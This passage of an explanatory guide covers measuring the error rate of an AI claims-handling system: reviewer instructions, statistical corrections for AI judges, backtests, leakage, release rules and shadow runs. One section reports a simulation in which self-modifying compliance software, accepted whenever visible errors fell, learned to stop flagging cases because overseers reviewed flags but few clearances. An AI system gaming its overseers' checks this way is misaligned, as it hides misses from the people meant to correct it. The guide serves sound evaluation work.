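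| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes judged faulty rose from 28% to 97%, although the notes, model and evidence stayed the same. The verdicts differed most on text under the wrong heading, where the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints and the lenient reviewer 88.5%, presumably because a misplaced sentence is worth moving but also easy to defend. Two of the three scribes also swapped places when ranked by the share of proposed errors upheld. A buyer therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates without seeing what each vendor told its reviewers.

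Neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate, and the researchers don't claim that either is. They asked two clinicians to judge samples without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the panel had accepted, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld every error they saw that the panel had rejected, nine for one and four for the other. The panel may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error that somebody points out to them, and we can't tell which from the study. The insurer's reviewers at least avoid the second problem, because they don't see the AI's decision.

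The insurer's written standard should include the reviewers' instructions, word for word. If the insurer has to change the instructions, it should have an old sample reviewed under both versions. Otherwise, stricter instructions will make the AI look as if it has got worse.

### When the answer key is wrong

A reviewer can still apply an agreed standard incorrectly. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. The researchers went back to the experts and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers were right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each uncorrected mistake in the key would have lowered its score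 by two percentage points.

Most of the errors the researchers first recorded were the experts' own. We should expect this when a good system is graded against a fallible answer key, because as real errors become rarer, the reviewer's mistakes make up more of the count. The insurer should have a second person recheck every apparent escape before counting it.

However, that recheck can only lower the rate, because it finds right decisions that the reviewer faulted but not wrong decisions that the reviewer passed. This hardly matters in physics, where an expert and an AI are unlikely to reach the same wrong number independently. But many claims can only be paid or refused, so a careless reviewer can easily agree with a wrong decision. The second person should also recheck a random sample of the decisions that the reviewer passed.

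### Correcting for a grader's known error rates

If the insurer knows how often a grader errs in each direction, it can correct the count of escapes. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real escapes that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of right decisions that it passes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other AI systems.

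Say that an AI judge rereads all 87,400 released claims, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 escapes. It also flags 3% of the 86,400 right decisions, or 2,592. The total is 3,492 claims, an apparent escape rate of 4.0% when the truth is 1.14%. In general:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

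true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer this is (0.03995 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.00995 / 0.87, which is 1.14%.

The correction is exact if the two error rates are exact, but a small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the insurer assumes a specificity of 97% and it is really 96%, the judge flags 5.0% of claims and the corrected estimate is 2.3%, double the true rate. If the specificity is really 98%, the corrected estimate is 0.01%, and the insurer will believe it has almost no escapes. Errors in the sensitivity matter far less. If the insurer assumes 90% and the sensitivity is really 80%, the estimate falls only to 1.01%.

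False alarms dominate because there are 86 right decisions for every escape. One percentage point of specificity corresponds to 864 claims, while one point of sensitivity corresponds to 10. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. When the assumed error rates are slightly off, a point of error in the false-alarm rate biases the result (1 − *p*) / *p* times as much as a point of error in the sensitivity, where *p* is the true failure rate.

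The insurer could measure the specificity more carefully, but measuring it to within half a point would take human verdicts on about 4,500 right decisions, and the corrected escape rate could still be off by almost 0.6 points. If people instead reviewed 4,500 random claims and counted the escapes, they would know the rate to within about 0.3 points without using an AI judge.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. To measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism, they had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, 5.1% of the pairs with one human and one AI reviewer matched, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 9.0%. Some of that width reflects differences between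 papers, but the labelled sample also had fewer than 164 non-matching pairs, which is too few to measure a false-alarm rate of about 3% precisely.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating the sensitivity and specificity. In *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), people review a small random sample of the cases that the AI judge has graded, and the average gap between their verdicts corrects the judge's overall average:

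estimate = judge's rate over all cases + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

A verdict is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". Suppose human reviewers find 11 escapes in 1,000 claims, and the judge flags 40 of the same 1,000. The average gap is (11 − 40) / 1,000, or −2.9 percentage points. If the judge flags 4.0% of all claims, the estimate is 4.0 − 2.9 = 1.1%.

This is right on average however poor the judge is, since the sample measures the judge's bias directly. But a single sample can be unlucky. If the judge happened to flag 45 of the 1,000 claims instead of 40, the estimate would drop to 0.6%, although the human reviewers had still found 11 escapes. A tuned version, PPI++, limits the damage by giving the judge less weight:

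estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate over all cases − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for the insurer is about 0.25. Only 900 of the 3,492 flagged claims are escapes, so each extra flag should count as about a quarter of an escape. With that value, the estimate from the unlucky sample is 1.1 + 0.25 × (4.0 − 4.5), or about 1.0%.

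Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method can beat the tuned version. They also tested the methods on human votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, using human labels for only a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, so the widest covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100.

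The first four rows below come from their formulas, using the insurer's figures and 1,000 human reviews. The last row is for a stratified audit, where the claims the judge flagged are one stratum and the claims it passed are the other.

| How the insurer uses 1,000 human reviews | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no AI judge | 0.34 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.63 |
| Plain PPI | 0.55 |
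| Tuned PPI | 0.30 |
| Stratified by the judge's flags, best split | 0.16 |

Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI are both worse than ignoring the judge. Tuned PPI is as precise as about 1,280 human reviews alone, which saves about 140 hours of reviewing a month. Choosing claims for human review seems a much better use of the judge than correcting its count. (The 0.16 is somewhat optimistic in practice. The best split takes about 650 claims from those the judge passed, and a sample of that size usually contains one escape or none.)

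AI judges compare better with human review when errors are common. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected AI judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human reviews used directly. The judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% if half of all decisions are wrong, but their formula gives about 99% for both at an escape rate of 1.14%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes was good enough to beat human review, though GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on an easier benchmark.

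### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased if the share of wrong decisions changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Suppose the escape rate doubles to 2.29% next month, and the insurer reuses this month's human reviews to save money. The judge now flags 5.0% of claims. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2.29%, plain PPI gives 2.1%, and tuned PPI gives 1.4%. Tuned PPI misses more than three quarters of the increase because it gives so little weight to the judge, the only source of new data. A fresh random sample of human reviews each month removes this bias.

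The condition on sensitivity and specificity often fails, and then Rogan–Gladen can do worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and the correction magnified the resulting error. Tuned PPI, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

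The insurer would run the same risk if it replaced its claims AI and kept using the judge's old error rates. The new system might make subtler mistakes, which the judge would catch less often. The judge's error rates can also change when its vendor updates it.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one (Youden's *J*) and distrusting corrected estimates when it is low. *J* is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A low *J* is a useful warning, but a high one shouldn't reassure the insurer. Its judge has a *J* of 0.87, and correcting that judge's count is still less precise than a plain audit. *J* also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which makes little sense when escapes are rare. The number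 of false alarms per real escape found, 2.9 here, would be more useful to the insurer.

For small human samples, Shen and colleagues propose estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned PPI. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If the range is wrong, the method adds a bias that more data may not remove.

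### Errors that no reviewer finds

All of these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. If two people review the same claims separately, their overlap gives some idea of how many errors both of them missed. The mathematician George Pólya suggested this for proofreaders, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then

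total number of errors ≈ a × b / c

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 5,000 released claims. One finds 40 escapes and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists, so together they have found 50. The second reviewer caught 20 of the first reviewer's 40. If that reviewer catches half of all escapes, the 30 on the second list are half of a total of 60, and both reviewers missed about ten. The estimated escape rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

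Ecologists call the method *capture–recapture* because they use it to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch a second time. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). With small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1, which gives 59.5 here and also works when the lists have no items in common.

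The argument requires the reviewers to be independent, and they seldom are. If neither knows about a recent change to the storm clause, both will miss every escape it causes, and the overlap will be the same whether there are 3 such escapes or 300. Even reviewers who never talk to each other tend to find the same errors easy to spot. Suppose the 5,000 claims contain 60 escapes, 30 obvious and 30 subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each then finds about 30, and about 25 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 37. The reviewers have already found about 35 between them, so they will conclude that they have nearly finished when about 25 escapes are still unseen.

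Shared blind spots are a particular problem with AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper made matching criticisms in about 21% of pairs, against about 3% for two human reviewers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models tended to name the same limitations of a study, while experts named different ones. If the insurer used two AI judges, the large overlap between their lists would make the number of unseen escapes look small. One human and one AI judge would probably be a better pair.

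*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares nine attempts by people and language models to pick out the relevant publications for a literature review. Of the 316 publications that proved relevant, seven were found in only one of the nine attempts, each time by a human. The 316 don't include relevant publications that were rejected in all nine attempts, so nobody can count those from this comparison.

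False finds instead make the estimate too high. Geneticists who misread an animal's DNA sample create a "ghost" that they never catch again, which makes the population look larger. If 10 of the first reviewer's 40 escapes were correct decisions, and the second reviewer rightly passed them, the formula should have used 30 × 30 / 20, which gives 45 instead of 60. The insurer should therefore recheck both lists before using the formula. If only real escapes remain, it should treat the result as a minimum. It could also plant known errors in the reviewers' pile to measure separately how many they miss.

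### When experts disagree

The two reviewers in this example gave the same verdict on 4,970 of the 5,000 claims, or 99.4%, but they agreed on only 20 of the 50 that either called wrong. Overall agreement is almost useless when errors are rare, because two people who each flagged 1% of claims at random would agree about 98% of the time.

Statistics that adjust for chance agreement don't fully solve this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists separately judged whether 908 criticisms were correct, and they agreed on 85.8%. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-adjusted measure, was 0.28, conventionally called "fair". Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82, or "almost perfect". The insurer should publish how many claims both reviewers called wrong and how many only one did.

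Some disagreements are oversights, as when one reviewer missed a page of the file and changes the verdict after seeing it. If both reviewers stand by their verdicts, a third can decide without knowing who gave which verdict, as in the Danish X-ray study. The insurer has to set this procedure in advance. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that human reviewers either agree or have settled their differences by such a rule.

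Other disagreements arise because the standard is unclear. If the reviewers differ over whether the policy covers storm damage to a fence that was already rotten, a third opinion settles that claim but not the next claim like it. Somebody with authority over the policy has to decide, add the ruling to the written standard and apply it to the whole sample, including claims the reviewers agreed on. Sometimes both answers are acceptable. Chandra and colleagues found two physics problems whose wording left a convention open, and they accepted the AI agents' different choices.

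Even then, experts will still disagree about some cases. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine, and their agreement was poor (an AC1 of 0.24). For such cases the insurer can report a range. Suppose that of the 30 claims on which its reviewers split, 22 turn out to be escapes that one reviewer missed, and 8 remain in dispute. The escape rate among the 5,000 claims is then 0.84% if the insurer counts none of the disputed decisions as wrong and 1.0% if it counts them all. Neither figure allows for errors that both reviewers missed. A majority vote would give a single figure, but it would hide the experts' disagreement over 8 of the 50 possible escapes.

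## How is a backtest on held-out cases run?

An audit covers decisions that have already reached customers. Before the insurer switches on a new claims AI, or a new version of the old one, it wants an idea of what the escape rate will be. So it runs a backtest on past claims that it held back from building and tuning. (Banks also use the word "backtest" for comparing a trading model's forecast losses with the actual ones.)

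### The procedure

The insurer first freezes everything that affects a decision: the model version, the prompts, the confidence thresholds, the rules and the handlers' instructions. If staff adjust a threshold halfway through, the result won't apply to any system the insurer will use. Freezing is harder when another company hosts the model. Akhtyamov (2026) points out in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* that the same settings can produce different behaviour if the provider changes the model or if a tool the model consults returns different data. The remedies are to pin the model version, record what the tools returned and keep sending the model a fixed set of test prompts.

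The next step is choosing the test cases, which should be later than any used to build or tune the system. Google sells banks a model that scores customers for money-laundering risk. Its documentation, Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model*, calls for testing on at least three complete calendar months that don't overlap with the training months. If the training data runs to the end of May, the earliest possible test months are June, July and August. Splitting the same months at random would be easier, but it would probably make the system look more accurate than it is, because claims from one storm would appear in both the training and test sets.

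The insurer then restores each file to its state at the moment when the AI would have decided, and sends it through the whole pipeline, including the human check. Handlers approve some wrong decisions, so treating every flagged decision as stopped would make the measured escape rate too low. The handlers should get the old files mixed in with new ones, or they may take more care than usual.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run may not be typical. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes an automated trading system that stores every model call. Its developers re-run unchanged prompts on the recorded inputs to measure this variation. The insurer could run each of the 2,000 claims three times and average the results, but the 6,000 runs would still provide only 2,000 independent cases.

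Finally, reviewers score the released decisions. They need a reference review to score against, because the handler who first settled the claim may have been wrong and the latest claims may not have an outcome yet. Suppose the checks release 1,748 of the 2,000 decisions, and 20 of the released decisions are wrong. The estimated escape rate is 20/1,748, or 1.14%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.8%.

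The insurer should also report the rate for each type of claim, because a good average can hide a bad result on, say, flood damage. These rates are often based on very few cases. Google's software, for example, reports the share of risky customers the model found for each type of crime. In the documentation's sample output, the model found three of the four risky customers for one type. That is 75%, but the exact interval runs from 19% to 99%.

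### Information from the future

An archived file contains more than the AI would have seen on the day of the decision. It may include the final settlement letter, a surveyor's report that arrived a week later or the customer's complaint. If the AI can read these during the backtest, a problem called *leakage*, it will do better than it could on a live claim.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how much label leakage can inflate a model's score. They trained simple models to predict which patients would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. Hospitals finalise these codes after the patient has left or died, so the codes can reveal the outcome, and "brain death" was among the strongest predictors. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976, meaning that it ranked a random patient who died above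 a random survivor 97.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Other leaks are harder to spot. One model relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea to predict death, though such an injury has little to do with dying. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. The database's documentation warns against using the codes in this way, yet 37 of 92 published studies that predicted something about the same hospital stay used them.

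Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use the time when the system stored each piece of data, because other dates can mislead. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission" but add the mark after the patient's stay. In the insurer's archive, a surveyor's report dated 3 March might not have been uploaded until 20 March, so an AI deciding the claim on 10 March could not have read it.

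### A model that has met the cases before

Cleaning the files doesn't help if the model already learned the answer in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a headline about Kodak's shares tripling on news of a government loan in July 2020. A language model trained on text from that month may "predict" the rise because it has read about it. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a correction for memorised outcomes and applied it to simulated share trading by five fairly small models. The correction reduced the average return of the most affected model by 67.1%.

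Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. If a model with no such memory would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this as a general result for forecasts that memory pulls towards the truth.

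The usual test for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is uninformative. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because a model knows more about the world shortly after its cutoff than a year later. An auditor would read that difference as a sign of leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule leakage out either.

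They prove that scores alone can't separate the two effects, however many questions the test includes. One solution is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, because honest knowledge fades gradually while memorised answers stop at once. Another is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the test events. If both lose honest knowledge at the same pace, any extra advantage the first model has on the older questions is leakage.

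The insurer can avoid most of this by testing only on claims that arose after the model's training cutoff. A general-purpose model probably wasn't trained on the insurer's private files, although its training data may include reports of a big storm or a court ruling on a disputed clause. The paper that discusses Kodak describes a simple test for memorization, in which the model is given only a company's name and a date. A model with no information about that day should decline to predict, so a confident answer suggests that it has memorized something.

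An AI that can search the web can also find the answer there. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four protections: a date filter in the search engine, a language model that checks the results for later information, date limits on the other tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. The date filter isn't enough on its own because later content gets past it, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes.

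### Using the same test too often

Held-out cases lose their value when people repeatedly use the results to choose between versions. Suppose the insurer tries 20 prompts on the same 2,000 claims, and all 20 have a true escape rate of 1.14%. Each should produce about 20 escapes, but some will produce fewer by chance. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will typically show only about 12 escapes, or 0.7%. The insurer will choose that prompt and report 0.7%, but the rate in practice will be 1.14%.

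Investors have long had this problem with trading strategies. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that finds the chance of picking a strategy that only fits the past data grows rapidly with the number tried. The insurer can use one set of claims to choose among its options and set another aside for a single final test. If it uses the second set to make a choice, it needs new claims for the final test. It can also choose and test on the same data if it corrects for the number of options, as Cho and Sun do below.

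### Thresholds that don't carry over

Even a single confidence threshold can fit one set of cases and fail on the next. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured this on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or checking whether an account balance reconciles. Four AI models did each task in three set-ups, giving 72 configurations.

Ahuja first counted how many of the 72 configurations would look good in a demonstration, defined as getting everything right in one run on one case, and found 57. Of those, only 32 also met a production standard, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, identical output from identical input, cited passages that exist, and confidence scores that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Inaccuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures but was the only problem in two. The other three of the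 25 failed solely because their answers changed between runs.

Ahuja used half the cases to set a confidence threshold that kept errors in the unreviewed output within 1%, then applied it to the other half to see how much of the output people would still have to check.

| Set-up | Share to review, threshold chosen with hindsight | Share to review, threshold set on the other half | Configurations that stayed within 1% |
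|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cites sources and states its confidence | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| Also rechecks its own work | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

The plain set-up never broke the limit because it states no confidence, so people have to review everything. Across the other two set-ups, seven of 40 configurations let too many errors through on the second half, using a threshold that had looked safe on the first. Ahuja says only the self-checking set-up fails to hold the limit, but the two set-ups held it in 16 and 17 configurations, a difference far too small to support that.

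The paper also states that choosing the threshold with hindsight understates the review work by a factor of about 2.7. That ratio is 100% divided by 37.5%, and it applies only to the plain set-up. For the tools that cite their sources and state their confidence, the ratio is 1.2. For the self-checking tools, the hindsight figure is higher than the figure from thresholds set in advance, presumably because some of those thresholds were too lenient.

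This is a small study by one person, who also chose the production standard. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so real error rates are probably higher. The correct answers for synthetic documents should be known exactly, but one in the answer key was wrong. A client that fell below every size threshold in the rules was recorded as meeting them. Two models were marked down for correct answers, and a third seemed perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and the error was found only because the result looked implausible.

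### Choosing how much to automate

A threshold set on half the cases comes with no guarantee. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) provides one for systems in which one model writes an answer and another scores it between 0 and 1. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer. A release rule sets the minimum score and the maximum number of rounds, and a person takes over any task that doesn't pass. With three possible minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and up to ten rounds, there are 30 rules to choose from.

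The organisation first runs the system on a series of pilot tasks, choosing one of the three minimum scores at random for each. When an answer passes, an expert judges whether it is right. An answer that passed in round 3 would have gone out under any limit of three or more rounds, so the expert's label counts for all of those limits.

Each rule then faces an exact binomial test. If *R* of the labelled answers would have been released under the rule and *B* of them are wrong, the p-value is

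p = P(B or fewer errors in R answers, if the true error rate is 5%)

A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is below the 5% limit. One error in 100 answers gives a p-value of 3.7%, and one error in 150 gives 0.4%.

Because there are 30 rules, a bad one could pass by luck. Cho and Sun allow a 10% chance of approving at least one bad rule and divide this allowance among the rules in advance. Each of the three ten-round rules gets a ninth of it, or 1.1%, because these rules automate the most. The other 27 share the rest. A rule with one error in 100 answers would pass a single test at the 10% level, but a ten-round rule tested at 1.1% would need a better result, such as one error in 150. The procedure, called a weighted Holm correction, starts with the rule that has the strongest evidence relative to its share. Each time a rule passes, its share goes to the remaining rules, and the procedure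 stops at the first failure.

The organisation picks the approved rule that automates the most work. If no rule is approved, people do all the work. The chosen rule's true error rate among released answers is at most 5%, with at least 90% probability.

Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about company financial reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, and the stronger GPT-6 Luna scored them. They set aside 1,000 questions for testing and repeated the selection 30 times for each number of labels. They also tested simpler rules that use no expert labels and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

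| How the release rule was chosen | Released without review | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert labels | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 3,000 expert labels | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 expert labels | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| No labels, score of 0.90 or more three times running | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| No labels, score of 0.95 or more five times running | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| No labels, score of 1.00 three times running | 1.30% | 0.00% |

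The average automated share rose from 2.50% to 24.17% because the method approved the same rule in more runs. That rule, a score of 1.00 within ten rounds, releases 25% of the questions. With 1,000 labels, the method had enough evidence to approve it in only 3 of 30 runs and automated nothing in the other 27. With 5,000 labels, it approved the rule in 29 runs. The error rate stayed at 1.20% because all the runs used the same 1,000 test questions, which produced essentially the same 3 errors among 250 released answers each time. On its own, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%.

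The method needs many labels, partly because no more than about one label in eight concerned the rule it eventually selected. The number needed also rises steeply as the system's error rate approaches the limit. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, a system with a true error rate of 5% needed 600 labels to reach its automation target reliably, while one with a rate of 9% needed 16,300.

The guarantee holds only if the system stays the same and new tasks resemble the pilot tasks. Cho and Sun split their questions at random rather than by date, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when the tasks change. The questions also come from a benchmark published in 2022, which the models may have seen in training.

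The labels are another weak point, since they didn't come from working financial experts. An automatic grader first marked 70% of answers wrong. After an AI system reviewed the results against the source documents and a researcher decided the ambiguous cases, the figure fell to 17%. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't determine reliably. A real organisation can't drop its unclear cases, which may well contain many of the errors.

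### Approving an update

Cho and Sun's guarantee no longer holds after any change to the system, so the insurer needs a way to test updates. It can run the old and new versions on the same past claims and compare them case by case. Akhtyamov studied this in a simulated credit business, where software flags or clears alerts about the owners of client companies. When a regulator changes how it interprets a rule, the software starts proposing changes to itself. On past cases, each proposal must reduce the type of error that prompted it by a statistically significant amount and get wrong at most 0.5% of the decisions that the current version gets right.

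In 90 simulated runs, 144 of 7,449 proposals passed the test, and none of them increased errors on the half of the past cases that the test never used. Akhtyamov also tried accepting any change that reduced visible errors in recent work. This let through 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs the software ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. Staff in the simulation review every flag but only 5% of clearances. They therefore see nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors is to stop flagging.

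The 0.5% limit was sometimes too strict. For the hardest change, the software had to multiply ownership stakes along a chain of companies, whereas the old version used only the first link. With the 0.5% limit, the test rejected the exactly correct update 24 times, and the system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. With a 1% limit, it recovered in all 10, and no harmful change got through. Both limits worked every time in the easier versions of this change.

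Random errors caused the rejections. The simulated software makes a random error on 2% of cases, and sometimes the error cancels out a mistake in the old version and produces the right answer by luck. The correct update makes the same error but has no mistake for it to cancel, so it gets those cases wrong. An update that changes many decisions will have many such cases. Akhtyamov proposes scaling the limit to the expected noise. The insurer could estimate this noise by running its current version twice on the same claims and counting how many decisions are right the first time and wrong the second.

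The past cases also need answers under the new rule. When Akhtyamov left the old answers in place, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were the correct update. If the insurer changes its storm clause, it should have its old storm claims judged again before testing an AI that applies the new wording.

The study used no language model, and the correct update was always among the options the software could try. Akhtyamov also acknowledges that the absence of harmful approvals is weak evidence, because the two halves of the past cases were so alike that a change which passed on one would nearly always pass on the other. The simulation shows that a limit can be too strict, but not how loose it can safely be.

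### Faults in the backtest itself

The software that runs a backtest can contain errors too. Yin and colleagues ran 15 investment strategies through five backtesting programs with the same prices and fees. Without fees, all five programs gave identical results. With fees, the results for most strategies differed by less than 0.75 percentage points, but the gap in total return reached 3.71 points for strategies that trade often. They also found seven undocumented defects in programs they examined. Backtrader, a popular program, divided the user's commission rate by 100 by default.

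Ahuja found two faults in the measurement code for the document study, and both had made the AI tools look better than they were. One was that the code set the review threshold with hindsight.

Yin and colleagues recommend running the same test in more than one program. The insurer probably has only one copy of its claims pipeline, but it can replay last month's claims and compare the decisions with those the live system made. If the two sets of decisions differ by more than the model's usual variation, something is wrong with the replay. A second programmer can also write the scoring code independently, as Ahuja did with a second set of calculations.

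### Shadow runs on live cases

In a *shadow run*, the AI processes new cases as they arrive while staff decide them as before, without seeing its output. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. It largely removes leakage, because the AI's decision is on record before anyone knows the answer. It also tests the system on the data it will receive in use.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In a shadow run at the clinic, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classed every kidney as obstructed.

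The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. A backtest on more of the original archive would not have revealed this, because all of its images were JPEGs.

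Offline tests are still needed alongside shadow runs. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compares the two for updates to robot software. The offline tests missed every case in which an update made the robot's repeated attempts at a task unstable, while the shadow run caught eight per trial. But the offline tests found most of the updates that stalled. A backtest can also cover several months of claims in a day and include rare types of claim on purpose, whereas a shadow run can only cover claims as they arrive.

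A shadow run leaves out the human check as well. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how the UK's National Health Service tried a system for prioritising chest X-rays while hiding its output from radiologists, so that the AI couldn't influence them. That protected patients, but such a trial can't show how often a radiologist would have accepted a wrong result. The insurer's shadow run would likewise miss the escapes that handlers approve, unless a separate group of handlers reviewed the AI's flagged decisions. There is no standard way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of silent trials in medicine that found huge variation in how researchers conduct them and what they measure.

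A good backtest result is useful only if it predicts what happens live. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines this for companies that test changes to AI products offline before trying them on users. The right evidence is a record of past changes, with the offline and live effect of each. Both effects are measured with error, which can make the connection between them look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, offline effects explain 60% of the variation in live effects, but the figure calculated from the raw data is only 24%. Sometimes the connection really is weak. On 183 past experiments from the news site Upworthy, Schultzberg's method sent every change to a live test rather than approving any on the offline result alone.

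If the insurer releases updates because they passed the backtest, and measures live results only for the doubtful ones, it won't find out if the backtest stops predicting the live escape rate. Schultzberg's remedy is to test a random sample of the approved updates live anyway.

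## What do real outcomes show, and what do they hide?

Audits and backtests usually score the AI against a reviewer's opinion. Outcomes analysis, a term also used in bank regulators' guidance on models, compares each decision with what happened later, such as whether a borrower stopped paying, an investigator uncovered a fraud, a patient fell ill or a customer won an appeal. It can reveal mistakes that no reviewer could have found in the file. But many wrong decisions never lead to a visible event, and when they do, the event can take years.

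### Joining decisions to later events

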